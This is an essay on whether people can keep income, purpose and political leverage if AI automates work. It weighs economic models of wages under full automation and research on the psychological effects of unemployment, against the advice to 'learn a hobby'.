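# Whether people can stay in control of a society whose work is automated, and whether "learn a hobby" answers mass job loss

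## The question, and the three things a job supplies

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) and employment, one person often says that AI will take all the jobs and leave people with nothing productive to do, and another answers that they can learn a hobby. This exchange raises older questions about how people who earn no wages get an income, whether a life can go well when nobody needs one's work, and who governs a society that machines keep running.

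The answer "learn a hobby" seems to have no single author, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given a prominent version. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, a student asked him in 2024 whether he worried about AI replacing his job. The linguistics blog Language Log has the transcript in its post *The future of AI*. In what Musk called the benign scenario, probably nobody would have a job. Anyone who still wanted one could do it "kind of like a hobby", while AI and robots provided the goods and services. Everyone would have a "universal high income", which he distinguished from a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of work or need). He thought this scenario was about 80% likely and said "all bets are off" in the other one.

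Musk would let people keep jobs as hobbies, whereas the usual advice is to take up a hobby in place of a job. The difference matters little, because either way people spend their days on something that nobody else depends on. At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, Musk predicted that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. He compared a future job to growing vegetables in the backyard when the shop already sells them, which is harder than buying them but which some people do because they like it (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*).

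The comparison is a good one. The gardener already has a backyard, a shop that will sell to him, and money to spend there, none of which comes from the gardening.

Others have given similar answers. Michael Wollowski, a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 5*, asks where jobless people will find self-worth, and suggests spiritual practice, learning from other cultures, or friendship. Musk has not kept to one forecast. *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that after a White House meeting on AI in September 2026 he said jobs would evolve and not disappear, and *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance'* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that he expected more demand for human labour. By November he was again talking about optional work and home-grown vegetables, on a podcast described in El Blog Salmón's *Elon Musk, dueño de Twitter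 y SpaceX, pronostica el fin del empleo*. Perhaps he expects jobs to evolve in the near future and work to become optional later. The forecast of optional work raises the question here, because nobody needs the advice about hobbies if jobs merely evolve.

### Income, purpose and power

In *80% Unemployment Rate*, someone asks Iowa State University's economists what would happen if robots and AI pushed unemployment to 80%. The writer divides the worry into three questions: what would all those people do to pass the time, how would they pay for it, and how would society function?

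Those questions match fairly well what paid work now supplies, which is income, purpose and power. Purpose here is meant broadly, and includes a timetable, company, standing among other people and the knowledge that somebody wants the work done. Power is the part people most easily forget.

A job most obviously supplies income, which also gives people some influence over what the economy produces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence over society in small steps, uses the example of coffee. A customer in a rich country can count on finding coffee for sale because farmers, shippers and baristas all have their own reasons to supply it. They supply it to him because he has money, and he has money mainly because he can do useful work. If that work disappears and nothing replaces the wage, shops have no particular reason to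 stock what he wants.

The economist Anton Korinek made a related point about purpose to Rogelberg, that people draw satisfaction from their relationships, most of which now come from work. A hobby can supply some of that. A choir, for example, has a timetable, a shared aim and company. But the original complaint was about having nothing *productive* to do, and it is less clear that a hobby can make people feel useful, since nobody goes hungry if a backyard gardener stops.

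The power a job supplies is leverage, meaning that workers can harm those in charge by withholding something they need, as in a strike. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people not only steer governments and markets on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also benefit simply because economies and states cannot run without them. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to keep people healthy and teach them to read, whatever it thinks of them. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay quoted in *Things look bleak for white collar jobs due to AI*, applies this to schools after work is automated, when parents might still want human teachers while nobody powerful has an incentive to fund the schools.

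The advice to learn a hobby addresses only the loss of purpose. A hobby brings in no income (one that does is a job), and people can't put pressure on a government by stopping a hobby, as workers can by going on strike. Anyone who offers this advice as an answer to mass job loss must therefore be assuming that income will come from somewhere else, and that people will still have a say without the leverage that work gave them. Both assumptions may turn out to be right, but the advice gives no reason to believe either.

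### Full automation and its milder relatives

How much the reply has to assume depends on which work machines have taken over. Full automation means that machines can do every economically useful task better or more cheaply than people. This definition leaves open whether people would still find some paid work, which economists dispute. It covers physical work as well as office work, which is one reason to doubt Musk's dates. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that she too expects full-scale automation eventually, but not on Musk's timetable, because robots remain expensive and highly specialised.

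In partial automation, machines take over some tasks and people move to others. Nearly all automation so far has been of this kind. Kulveit and colleagues mention weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic. Calculators took over the arithmetic, but people still had to decide what was worth calculating. Even the 80% unemployment in the letter to Iowa State would count as partial automation, though a severe case. One worker in five would still have a job, and employers would presumably need those workers badly. The economists answered that the scenario was possible, but that their profession expects a whole new set of jobs to appear. That expectation depends on there being work left for people to move into.

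A temporary rise in unemployment is also different. In a recession, customers spend less and firms lay people off, then hire again when spending recovers. This gives the jobless a reason to wait or retrain, and everyone else a reason to support them in the meantime, because their labour will soon be worth paying for again.

Keeping these apart matters when interpreting the evidence. A retired teacher who is content with a pension, a vote and a greenhouse doesn't show that the hobby reply would work under full automation. She earned her pension by working for decades, and the taxes and contributions of people who still work help to pay it. Under full automation there would be no such workers. Conversely, a man who is miserable after losing his job may be miserable partly because his neighbours still have theirs, and full automation would remove that source of shame.

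### Labour share and capital income

Economists' standard measure of how far income depends on work is the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work. The rest is capital income, which people receive for owning shares, land, machines, computing power and the like. Scheid (2026), writing for the financial data company S&P Global, describes capital income as the part that reaches business owners as profits, interest or rent. Many people receive both, such as a nurse with a pension fund, but most households depend far more on pay for work.

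Kulveit and colleagues put the labour share of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) at around 60% for over a century. The latest official figure is lower. It was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). (For the second quarter the government had earlier published 52.9% and then, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, a shade less, so it has presumably revised that quarter upwards since.)

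Part of the gap between 60% and 53% comes from measurement. The 53% covers only nonfarm business, about three-quarters of GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) explains that this sector excludes government, non-profit institutions and households, and that the Bureau estimates the labour income of the self-employed by assuming they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. The fall is still large within the Bureau's own series. Scheid gives an average of 62.4% for the 1980s, and Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000. The drop since then, about eleven percentage points in a little over 25 years, is hard to reconcile with the idea of a constant share.

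A separate measure has drawn more headlines. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses Commerce Department figures that compare employees' pay and benefits with the country's gross domestic income. On that measure, 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of American income. Corporate profits meanwhile reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The 49.6% and 53.0% figures measure different things, so the gap between them is not meaningful.

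The decline in workers' share of output is decades old and should not be mistaken for the start of full automation. GDN Online attributes it to weaker unions and the move of well-paid factory work abroad, with automation and possibly AI as more recent influences. In the quarter when the share hit its record low, Americans worked slightly more hours than in the previous quarter, their hourly pay after inflation was 1.0% higher than a year earlier, and employers had about 7.5 million job openings in the final month. Workers were getting a smaller share of a larger output, so the complaint is about distribution and has little to do with a lack of work.

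The labour share shows how much income would have to be replaced if work were fully automated. Of every $100 that American nonfarm businesses produce, $53 now goes to people for their work. Without that payment, the same people would need $53 from capital income or government transfers. If machines also raised output tenfold, the $53 would be about 5% of the total. Musk can sound so relaxed about money because, in an economy that rich, keeping everyone at today's standard of living would cost the owners very little, though somebody would still have to decide to make the payment and keep making it.

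### The reply as an argument

Spelled out, the hobby reply needs four premises.

1. Machines produce enough for everyone to live well.
2. People who do no paid work receive a share of that output which they can live on.
3. People can live well when nobody needs their work.
4. People keep the authority to maintain the arrangement, and to repair it when it goes wrong.

If all of these are true, "learn a hobby" is a sensible answer to the worry about having nothing productive to do. If any of them is false, the advice may still be pleasant to follow, but it doesn't answer that worry.

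Musk has said a lot about abundance but almost nothing about how people would get a share of it. At an investment conference in November 2026, he predicted that a digital superintelligence could build anyone a castle "as a side project" and promised a "universal extremely high income". International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* found that his remarks included no plan for funding or distribution. Abundance alone doesn't provide either, since a warehouse can be full while the people outside have no claim on its contents. Samuel Solomon, a labour economist at Temple University, told Rogelberg that even where people accept the need for a basic income, finding the political will to pay one is a separate problem.

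Musk questions the premise about living well. At VivaTech he called meaning the real question of the benign scenario, and tentatively suggested that humans might give AI its purpose. He did not address authority, which here means the ability to change what happens as well as the legal right to decide. Yet he told the same audience that the Culture novels, by the Scottish writer Iain Banks, give the best picture of a future with superintelligent AI, and those novels describe a society whose people live well but mostly don't run it. In the summary that Language Log reproduces, they can have almost anything without working, and very advanced AIs known as Minds do most of the planning and administration.

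A defender of the hobby reply could take that route deliberately by giving up the premise about authority and trusting the machines, or whoever owns them, to keep providing for everyone. This position is coherent, but it requires much more of people than taking up a hobby, and hardly anyone who gives the advice mentions that. Musk's two scenarios obscure the issue because one is benign by definition and the other is a catastrophe. In a case between them, the machines work exactly as their makers intended and the shops are full, but most people have no influence over who gets what.

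The premises also differ in what happens if they fail. If people were wretched without work that others need, but still had an income and real authority, they could do something about it, such as reserving some jobs for human beings. If they were happy with their hobbies but had lost that authority, their daily lives might look the same for a while, because the payments would still arrive and the hobbies would continue. They might discover the loss only when somebody cut the payments and they tried to get them restored.

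## Whether full automation would leave people any productive work

Most economists distrust the prediction that machines are about to end work, which they have heard many times. They say it rests on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. The amount isn't fixed, because when a machine makes something cheaper, people usually buy more of it or spend what they save on something else that somebody has to make.

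In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave several examples of occupations where employment held steady or grew despite automation. Cash machines made it cheaper for banks to open branches, and each branch still needed tellers for work the machines couldn't do, so the number of tellers grew. About a decade ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be more or less extinct within five years. There are now more radiologists, and they use AI enthusiastically. Machine translation was close to human quality nearly ten years ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly the same. Successive generations of software tools made programmers far more productive, but their employment still rose by a factor of roughly 10,000 because people kept finding more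 software to write.

Technology also creates tasks that nobody did before, which is why Iowa State's economists expected a whole new set of jobs even after 80% unemployment. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that these tasks are as new as they look. Their example is writing instructions for chatbots, which consists of deciding what you want, typing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of those things long before chatbots existed. If new jobs only recombine old abilities, a machine that already has those abilities can do a new job as soon as it exists.

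In each of Narayanan's examples, people did the part of the job that the machine left undone, but full automation would leave no such part. *The economics of transformative AI* summarizes a talk by Korinek, including his view that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. He thinks it created jobs in the past because production could not expand without people.

### Comparative advantage

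One argument that jobs would survive still works even if machines are better than people at everything. David Ricardo used it two centuries ago to explain why a country gains by trading even with a neighbour that makes every product more efficiently. The argument rests on comparative advantage, which a producer has in a product if it gives up less other output to make it than anyone else would.

Suppose an hour of computing can produce 100 reports or 50 meals, and an hour of a person's work can produce 1 report or 2 meals. The computer is much better at both, but it could write two reports in the time it takes to make a meal, while the person could write only half a report in the time she takes to make one. The economy therefore produces more if she cooks. If she switches from reports to meals for an hour, it loses one report and gains two meals. The computer can then make two fewer meals,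 which frees 2.4 minutes, enough for four reports. The total number of meals is unchanged, and there are three more reports.

A cook's pay depends on the rent for an hour of computing, because as long as computers make some of the meals, the cost of a computer-made meal sets the price she can charge.

| | Computing rents for $500 an hour | Computing rents for $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a report | $5 | 1 cent |
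| Price of a meal | $10 | 2 cents |
| What she earns in an hour of reports | $5 | 1 cent |
| What she earns in an hour of cooking | $20 | 4 cents |

Cooking is her best option in both columns, so comparative advantage gives her a job in both. It doesn't guarantee a living wage.

Although her wage falls from $20 to 4 cents, an hour of her work buys two meals either way. It buys less only of things whose prices haven't fallen along with the price of computing. Housing is the obvious example, since it needs land, and machines can't make much more of that. If a room costs $20 a night, she can pay for it with one hour's cooking when computing is expensive, but needs 500 hours when it is cheap. The price of a room could even rise if owners of computers want the same land for data centres. The ingredients of the meals need land too, which the example leaves out. Whether people could live on their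 wages under full automation therefore depends a good deal on how much of what they need is in limited supply.

Even the guarantee of a job holds only if employing someone costs nothing beyond the wage. An employer has to give the cook a kitchen, tell her what to make and deal with her mistakes, and if this costs more than 4 cents an hour, nobody will hire her. A minimum-wage law would also rule out the job.

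A 500-fold fall in the cost of machine work is plausible. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a $5 report would cost 1 cent in about two and a half years. Epoch AI measured this on mathematics, science and games of skill, so the trend may not extend to work such as cooking. Even if AI work becomes much cheaper, the price of renting computing power may not fall close to zero, because people may find more valuable uses for it. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents based on the most advanced models at once, far fewer than the number of people who work.

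### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh built a model of how wages might behave on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can perform every task a human can. The model divides all human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. It assumes that machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, which rises steadily, and that only people can do the tasks above that level. It also assumes that doing more of one task increases the need for others, much as a carmaker with more engines needs more wheels.

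Automation raises wages at first, because machines supply more of everything they can do, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But it also crowds people into fewer and fewer tasks, and eventually this lowers wages by more than the first effect raises them. Korinek and Suh show that labour stops being scarcer than capital once the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With ten units of capital to one of labour, that fraction is ten-elevenths, or 91%. In their simulation of this case, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Soon afterwards, wages fall by about 85%, although a tenth of all tasks still require a person.

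Capital doesn't stay fixed, of course. Automation makes investment more profitable, people build more machines, and labour becomes scarce again relative to capital. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment, and simulate four versions of it:

- In business as usual, machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages grow more or less in step.
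- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
- In a sudden bout of automation, machines quickly take over a large fraction of tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when investment has caught up.

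Korinek writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may fall if automation moves too quickly, even if it is never complete.

"Collapse" here means that an hour of work ends up earning the same as a unit of capital, and stays at that level. The parameter values that Korinek and Suh publish imply a starting wage of about 1.4 in the model's units and a final wage of 0.5. Workers would end up with little more than a third of their original pay in an economy growing by 18% a year.

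The result depends mainly on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. Korinek and Suh think it does because the human brain has finite computing power. If there were no limit, and enough hard tasks always remained, wages could rise for ever. Limited natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed stock of a resource such as minerals, which earns a tenth of all income, to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years labour is no longer scarce, even though some tasks remain that no machine can do.

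### Wages that level off while the economy grows

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a gentler result in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), which divides work into two kinds. To keep growing, an economy needs more bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or doing science, but it doesn't need more supplementary work, for which he suggests crafts, hospitality and live performance as likely examples. As computing power grows, machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, because automating it would use computing power that is worth more elsewhere.

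Restrepo argues that the owners of computers would put some of them to cooking, even though comparative advantage might suggest that people and machines should specialise, because machine output can grow and human output can't. If only people cooked, a tenfold increase in reports wouldn't increase the number of meals, and the shortage of meals would hold up everything else. Once computers cook too, people can carry on cooking alongside them, as the cook in the example does, but their limited output no longer holds anything up.

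Restrepo then calculates wages much as in the example, with each person earning the value of the computing power she saves. An hour of cooking saves one twenty-fifth of an hour of computing, which is worth $20 if computing rents for $500 an hour. His general formula for the wage in bottleneck work is W = A × CEU, where CEU is the computing power needed to replace the person at the most computationally demanding work she can do, and A is the amount of goods that one more unit of computing power produces. People who do the supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than this, because otherwise it would be profitable to automate that work too.

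The model offers some hope because A settles at a fixed level above zero. Twice as much computing makes twice as many goods, so each unit of computing is still worth the same amount of goods. Wages stop growing but don't disappear, though the labour share tends to zero because everything else keeps growing. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together manage 10^21. That would make today's computers equal to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. He cites an estimate that computing could one day reach 10^54 operations a second, which would make the work of several billion brains a negligible share of the total.

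He also proves that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way. They would make as much there as they used to. If their wages outside were lower than that, moving them to the zone would increase total output, and in a competitive economy somebody would already have moved them.

This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, whose workers lose almost two-thirds of their pay, but the two results use different baselines. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which people have their skills and no computing power. Korinek and Suh start from something like today's economy, where people earn far more than they could alone because they work with machines that require human labor. In their model, the final wage is exactly what workers would earn if machines could do nothing. So in both models, workers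 can lose the premium they get from working with machines, which is most of their pay today. Restrepo's guarantee also assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. He accepts that the proof fails if the AGI-free zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land or energy, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

The transition could be rough in either case. If a shortage of computing holds automation back, Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually. If the shortage is of know-how, people with a particular skill could see their pay drop the day somebody automates the last task that needs it. Once the transition is over, he writes, "we would not be missed" if we stopped working.

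### Falling labour share, rising wages

The labour share has already been falling for decades, but Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that American workers have become richer over that time. A technology that reduces the labour share can still raise wages if it raises output enough, because an hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If the labour share falls from 60% to 50% while output per hour rises from $100 to $130, the hourly wage rises from $60 to $65.

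They find that for any given amount of capital per worker, one labour share maximises wages. They estimate that the actual share is above this level in all twelve rich countries they study. For the United States, they calculate that a 1% fall in the share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) goes with a rise of about 2.4% in the average wage, and that the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

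I would put less weight on the size of these estimates than on the general point.

Their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so measuring capital in cents instead of dollars would seem to change the answer. They also assume competitive markets, and accept that wages would fall if labour's share of income were shrinking because powerful firms were keeping more for themselves.

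The result also doesn't carry over to full automation. Autor and Kausik's data end in 2019 for America and by 2021 elsewhere, and describe economies in which machines still needed people. With a fixed amount of capital per worker, a labour share of zero means a wage of zero. As the share approaches zero, wages can avoid falling only if output per worker grows as fast as the share shrinks. Restrepo assumes computing power will make that growth possible.

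### Barnett's claim and the reply

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reached the bleaker conclusion that people's wages could fall below what they need to stay alive. He considered a technology that can replace human workers in every task. Firms could run enormous numbers of these artificial workers, and each extra worker, human or artificial, would add less to output than the one before. Since a competitive firm pays a worker what the last one hired adds, human wages would fall too. Barnett replied, correctly, to the objection from comparative advantage that it does not show how high wages will be. He also answered the objection that AI would raise wages by speeding up technological progress, arguing that progress must one day run into limits and that wages would crash when it did.

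A critic replying on the forum LessWrong found this hard to believe. He asked who would buy the economy's output if nobody had wages, and expected governments to provide welfare long before anyone starved. His main economic objection was that Barnett had treated AI as extra labour, which pushes wages down. He argued that AI is really capital, like a loom or a train, and that more capital has pushed wages up throughout the industrial era. He also expected automation to arrive unevenly, with call centre jobs going early and doctors' jobs lasting a long time, while people moved up to managing teams of AI workers and eventually to roles similar to a board member's.

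Unevenness does make a sudden collapse across all occupations less likely. But the point about capital fails under full automation. Korinek and Suh treat AI as capital throughout, and wages still collapse in their model. Looms and trains raised wages because they needed weavers and drivers, or because the people they displaced could do something that machines couldn't. Once machines can do every task, calling them equipment rather than workers doesn't change their effect on wages.

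Barnett and the critic disagree less about living standards than the title of Barnett's piece suggests. Barnett ends it by saying that people may live comfortably on investments, welfare or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) repeat the prediction about wages but expect most people to be vastly better off. The critic also expects people to live increasingly from what they own. Both therefore rely on income from capital and transfers, which is a separate matter from whether anyone will pay for human work.

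### Work that people want a person to do

Under the assumptions so far, it makes no difference whether a person or a machine produces the same meal. The economist Daniel Susskind thinks that some paid work would remain under full automation because people care who does it. He accepts the argument from comparative advantage, with the same warning about wages, and adds two further reasons.

Some work may remain for people because customers prefer a human being. They might value a painting partly because a person made it, or enjoy watching someone test the limits of human ability, as they do in chess, which became more popular after computers could easily beat the world champion. They might also want somebody to feel their distress as well as understand it. Susskind thinks that machines are already good at recognising emotions but have made no progress at feeling them, so a dying patient who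 wants another person to share in what is happening can't get that from a machine. He cautions that this preference has limits, since people used to chat to cashiers but most of them only wanted to pay for their shopping.

The other reason is moral. Many people believe that a person should hand down a prison sentence or decide to fire a weapon, even if a machine would do it better. Those who believe this because they expect human judgment to produce better outcomes will have less reason to insist on it as machines improve, but those who think only a person has the standing to judge another person will have as much reason as before.

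Susskind also expects tastes to shift. A patient who prefers a human doctor today may stop preferring one if a machine is much more likely to save her life. Restrepo goes further and suggests that enough computing could make up for any lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows you perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether you would still insist on seeing a human one. Some people surely would. The cost of the machine limits a human therapist's pay when clients want only what the therapist does, but not when they want the therapist to be a person.

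How many people this kind of work could employ depends first on how much customers spend on it. If they spent a tenth of all income on things they wanted only from other people, then, leaving aside premises and materials, the labour share could never fall below 10%, whatever machines could do. That is much less than today's 53%, but in an economy ten times as large, a 10% share would give workers $100 for every $53 they receive now. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep growing even after full automation becomes possible if enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, are reserved for humans.

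The number of jobs also depends on what customers want from people. If everyone wanted five hours a week of somebody else's undivided attention, and a working week lasted 30 hours, one person in six would have a full-time job providing it. Performance would employ far fewer people, because a single chess champion can entertain millions. It would provide a living for a few stars, and most other performers would be amateurs. So care, teaching and company could employ a large part of the population, but art and sport probably couldn't, and no country needs many judges. All of these jobs also need customers with money, and under full automation most of that money would have to come from somewhere other than wages.

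### Employment in late 2026

The American labour market was still far from full automation in late 2026. Hours of work and real hourly pay were still rising in the quarter when the labour share hit its record low. National figures like these could hide losses among particular groups, such as young people trying to enter the occupations that use AI most.

Programmers took up AI quickly, so software is a useful place to look for early job losses. Narayanan reports that he and his colleagues examined companies that had blamed AI for layoffs, and found that all of them were under financial pressure and had used AI as a convenient excuse. He thinks writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job to begin with. The rest is working out what customers need and taking responsibility for what the company delivers, which AI has not reduced. His group also tested AI agents released over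 roughly two years. Their accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability, which includes whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time, improved by only five or ten percentage points. Because agents still fail unpredictably, an employer can't easily hand one a whole job.

Narayanan expects the reorganisation of work to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners first tried putting electric generators where their steam engines had been, and took about 40 years to learn to lay out the whole factory differently. He may be right about the pace, though he makes an exception for a future discontinuity. He also accepts that in the distant future people may no longer be able to stay ahead by using AI as a tool.

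The evidence from 2026 does not show mass job loss, but it does not rule it out. Rising wages are little reassurance, because in Korinek and Suh's simulations wages also rise at first in the scenario where they later collapse. A better warning sign would be workers crowding into fewer and fewer kinds of work, which in the model begins well before their wages start to fall.

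## What losing work does to people, and what free time with income does

People who answer mass job loss with "learn a hobby" assume that people wouldn't suffer if machines did all the work, or that they could get over it. Nobody can test this directly, but for about ninety years researchers have studied people who lost their jobs, retired, or received money they hadn't worked for.

### Marienthal

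The Austrian village of Marienthal depended on a single mill, which closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932, three-quarters of the village's families had nobody in work. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village, and much of their best-known evidence is about how people spent their days.

The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, recounts that they borrowed fewer library books, left their political parties and stayed away from cultural events. Jobless men walked more slowly down the street and stopped more often. The researchers also described growing apathy and ill will towards others.

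These findings are some evidence against "learn a hobby" as an answer to job loss. Reading is a cheap hobby, yet the villagers read less once they had all day for it. But they had lost their wages as well as their work, and worry about money could have caused the same apathy.

Jahoda later explained the harm by distinguishing a job's manifest function from its latent ones. *Psychische Folgen von Arbeitsplatzverlust und Arbeitslosigkeit* (Paul, Zechmann and Moser, 2016) describes her theory in a review of the research. The manifest function is to earn money. The latent functions, which nobody takes a job specifically to get, are a timetable, regular activity, social status, contact with people outside the immediate family, and a part in shared aims. Jahoda thought these met deep-seated psychological needs, and that in modern societies only paid work met them well enough. She considered leisure,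 volunteering and religious activity inadequate substitutes. If she was right, "learn a hobby" is bad advice even for someone whose income is secure.

Other psychologists have explained the harm differently. David Fryer objected that Jahoda had neglected poverty, which prevents people from planning their lives and pursuing their goals. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser proposed that unemployed people suffer because they value work and don't have it. In support, they found that unemployed people are about as committed to paid work as employed people. They also found that stronger commitment goes with feeling worse among unemployed people, but not among employed people.

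The three explanations lead to different predictions about a world without work. If Fryer is right, a secure income should remove most of the harm. If Paul and Moser are right, the harm should fade as people stop expecting themselves and each other to have jobs. If Jahoda is right, it will last until something other than work provides a timetable, company and shared aims.

### The size of the harm

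*Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) gives the standard estimate. It combined 237 studies that compared people at a single point in time and 87 that followed them for longer. Unemployed people were more distressed than employed people by 0.51 standard deviations on average. If distress follows a bell curve, the average unemployed person is more distressed than about 70% of people with jobs. About a third of the unemployed (34%) had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed.

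Distressed people may be more likely to lose their jobs and slower to find new ones, in which case unemployment would not cause all of their distress. Paul and Moser checked this by looking at changes over time, and found that people's mental health got worse when they lost a job and better when they found one. They also looked at studies of factory closures, where everyone loses their job regardless of their mental health. The harm in those studies was only slightly smaller than in the others. People who went on to lose their jobs were already more distressed than their colleagues, but this selection effect was weak.

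A more recent meta-analysis, *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, puts the difference lower, at 0.19 standard deviations, based on 38 studies that followed people over time, most of them from 2012 or later. On that estimate, the average unemployed person is more distressed than about 58% of employed people. Selection probably explains some of the gap between the two estimates, because the 0.51 comes from comparing different people at one moment and so includes any distress that unemployed people had before they lost work. The newer analysis also found that symptoms declined after people returned to work, but rated the certainty of the evidence as low. It seems safe to say that unemployment harms mental health, though perhaps by less than the 0.51 estimate suggests.

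Paul and colleagues report that distress rises steeply during the first nine months of unemployment, then settles in the second year at a level below its peak but still well above that of people with jobs. Distress may ease because some people develop interests outside work that give them a sense of competence and independence, as the hobby reply would predict, or because some stop caring about work. A few studies suggest that distress rises again after about two and a half years, but not many have followed people for that long.

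Unemployed people can be helped by things other than a job. Programmes for them reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations among those who remained out of work. Community involvement also seems to help people cope, while searching hard for a job is associated with slightly worse mental health. Under full automation, nobody would have to apply for jobs and face rejection.

### Work compared with cash

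Paul and Moser found that unemployment does more harm in countries that are poorer, more unequal or have weak protection for the unemployed. This suggests that money matters a good deal. But Susskind notes that many studies find a substantial fall in well-being even after they adjust for lost income.

One woman in Marienthal said she wanted to return to the factory, and not only for the money. She complained that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive." *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes her and reports an experiment that separated work from pay. Its participants were Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. They could not legally take formal jobs, and only 11% had done any work in the previous month. They spent about eight waking hours a day on activities such as napping or sitting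 idle.

Hussam and colleagues randomly divided 745 adults into three groups for eight weeks. They offered one group part-time work, usually three days a week, walking round the neighbourhood four times a day and recording what people were doing. They paid the second group the same amount for answering a weekly survey, and the third only a small fee.

Work raised an index of well-being, which included depression, stress, self-worth and life satisfaction, by 0.21 units. Cash raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. People in the work group were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than those who received only the small fee. At the end, 69% of the work group were willing to work another week without pay, and 77% of those would have chosen the unpaid work over an easier activity that paid about $2.50.

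This study is the best evidence that an income alone doesn't replace a job. It is weaker evidence about hobbies, because no group received cash together with an interesting unpaid project. The refugees had few ways to spend their time, and the job was light, sociable and part-time. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings.

Evidence from Sweden, a richer country, shows more benefit from money. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed a large sample of lottery players 5 to 22 years after a major draw. They compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing, so luck accounted for the difference in wealth. The winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, mainly because they were more satisfied with their finances, and the effect showed no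 sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Lindqvist and colleagues conclude that wealth changes how people judge their lives more than how they feel from day to day.

The study suggests that unearned money doesn't ruin people's lives. But the winners could keep their jobs, so the study doesn't show whether people would do as well if their jobs disappeared too.

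### Retirement and the expectation to work

Retirement offers a way to test whether unemployed people suffer because others expect them to have a job. When someone who has been out of work for years starts to draw a pension, his days hardly change and his income often stays much the same, but people no longer expect him to work.

In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) compared 696 people who had retired after at least two years of unemployment with about 2,100 who had retired from jobs. The data came from a German survey that interviewed about 20,000 people every year from 1984 to 2009 and asked them to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10.

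| | Last interview before retirement | First interview after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Retired from unemployment | 6.12 | 6.47 |
| Retired from a job | 7.17 | 7.16 |

The unemployed became happier with their lives when they retired, although they had gained no timetable, colleagues or shared aims. Jahoda's latent functions can't easily explain this, unless the change in status is enough by itself. Hetschko and colleagues explain it by social norms. People of working age feel they should have a job, and those without one fall short of that standard until they are too old for it to apply.

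Retirement came with a small rise in income, and some of the unemployed no longer had to look for work, but Hetschko and colleagues still found the effect after adjusting for both. They also found a larger gain among people who had not chosen to retire, which makes it less likely that people retired because they were already feeling better. Relief at no longer dealing with the unemployment office may still account for part of the gain.

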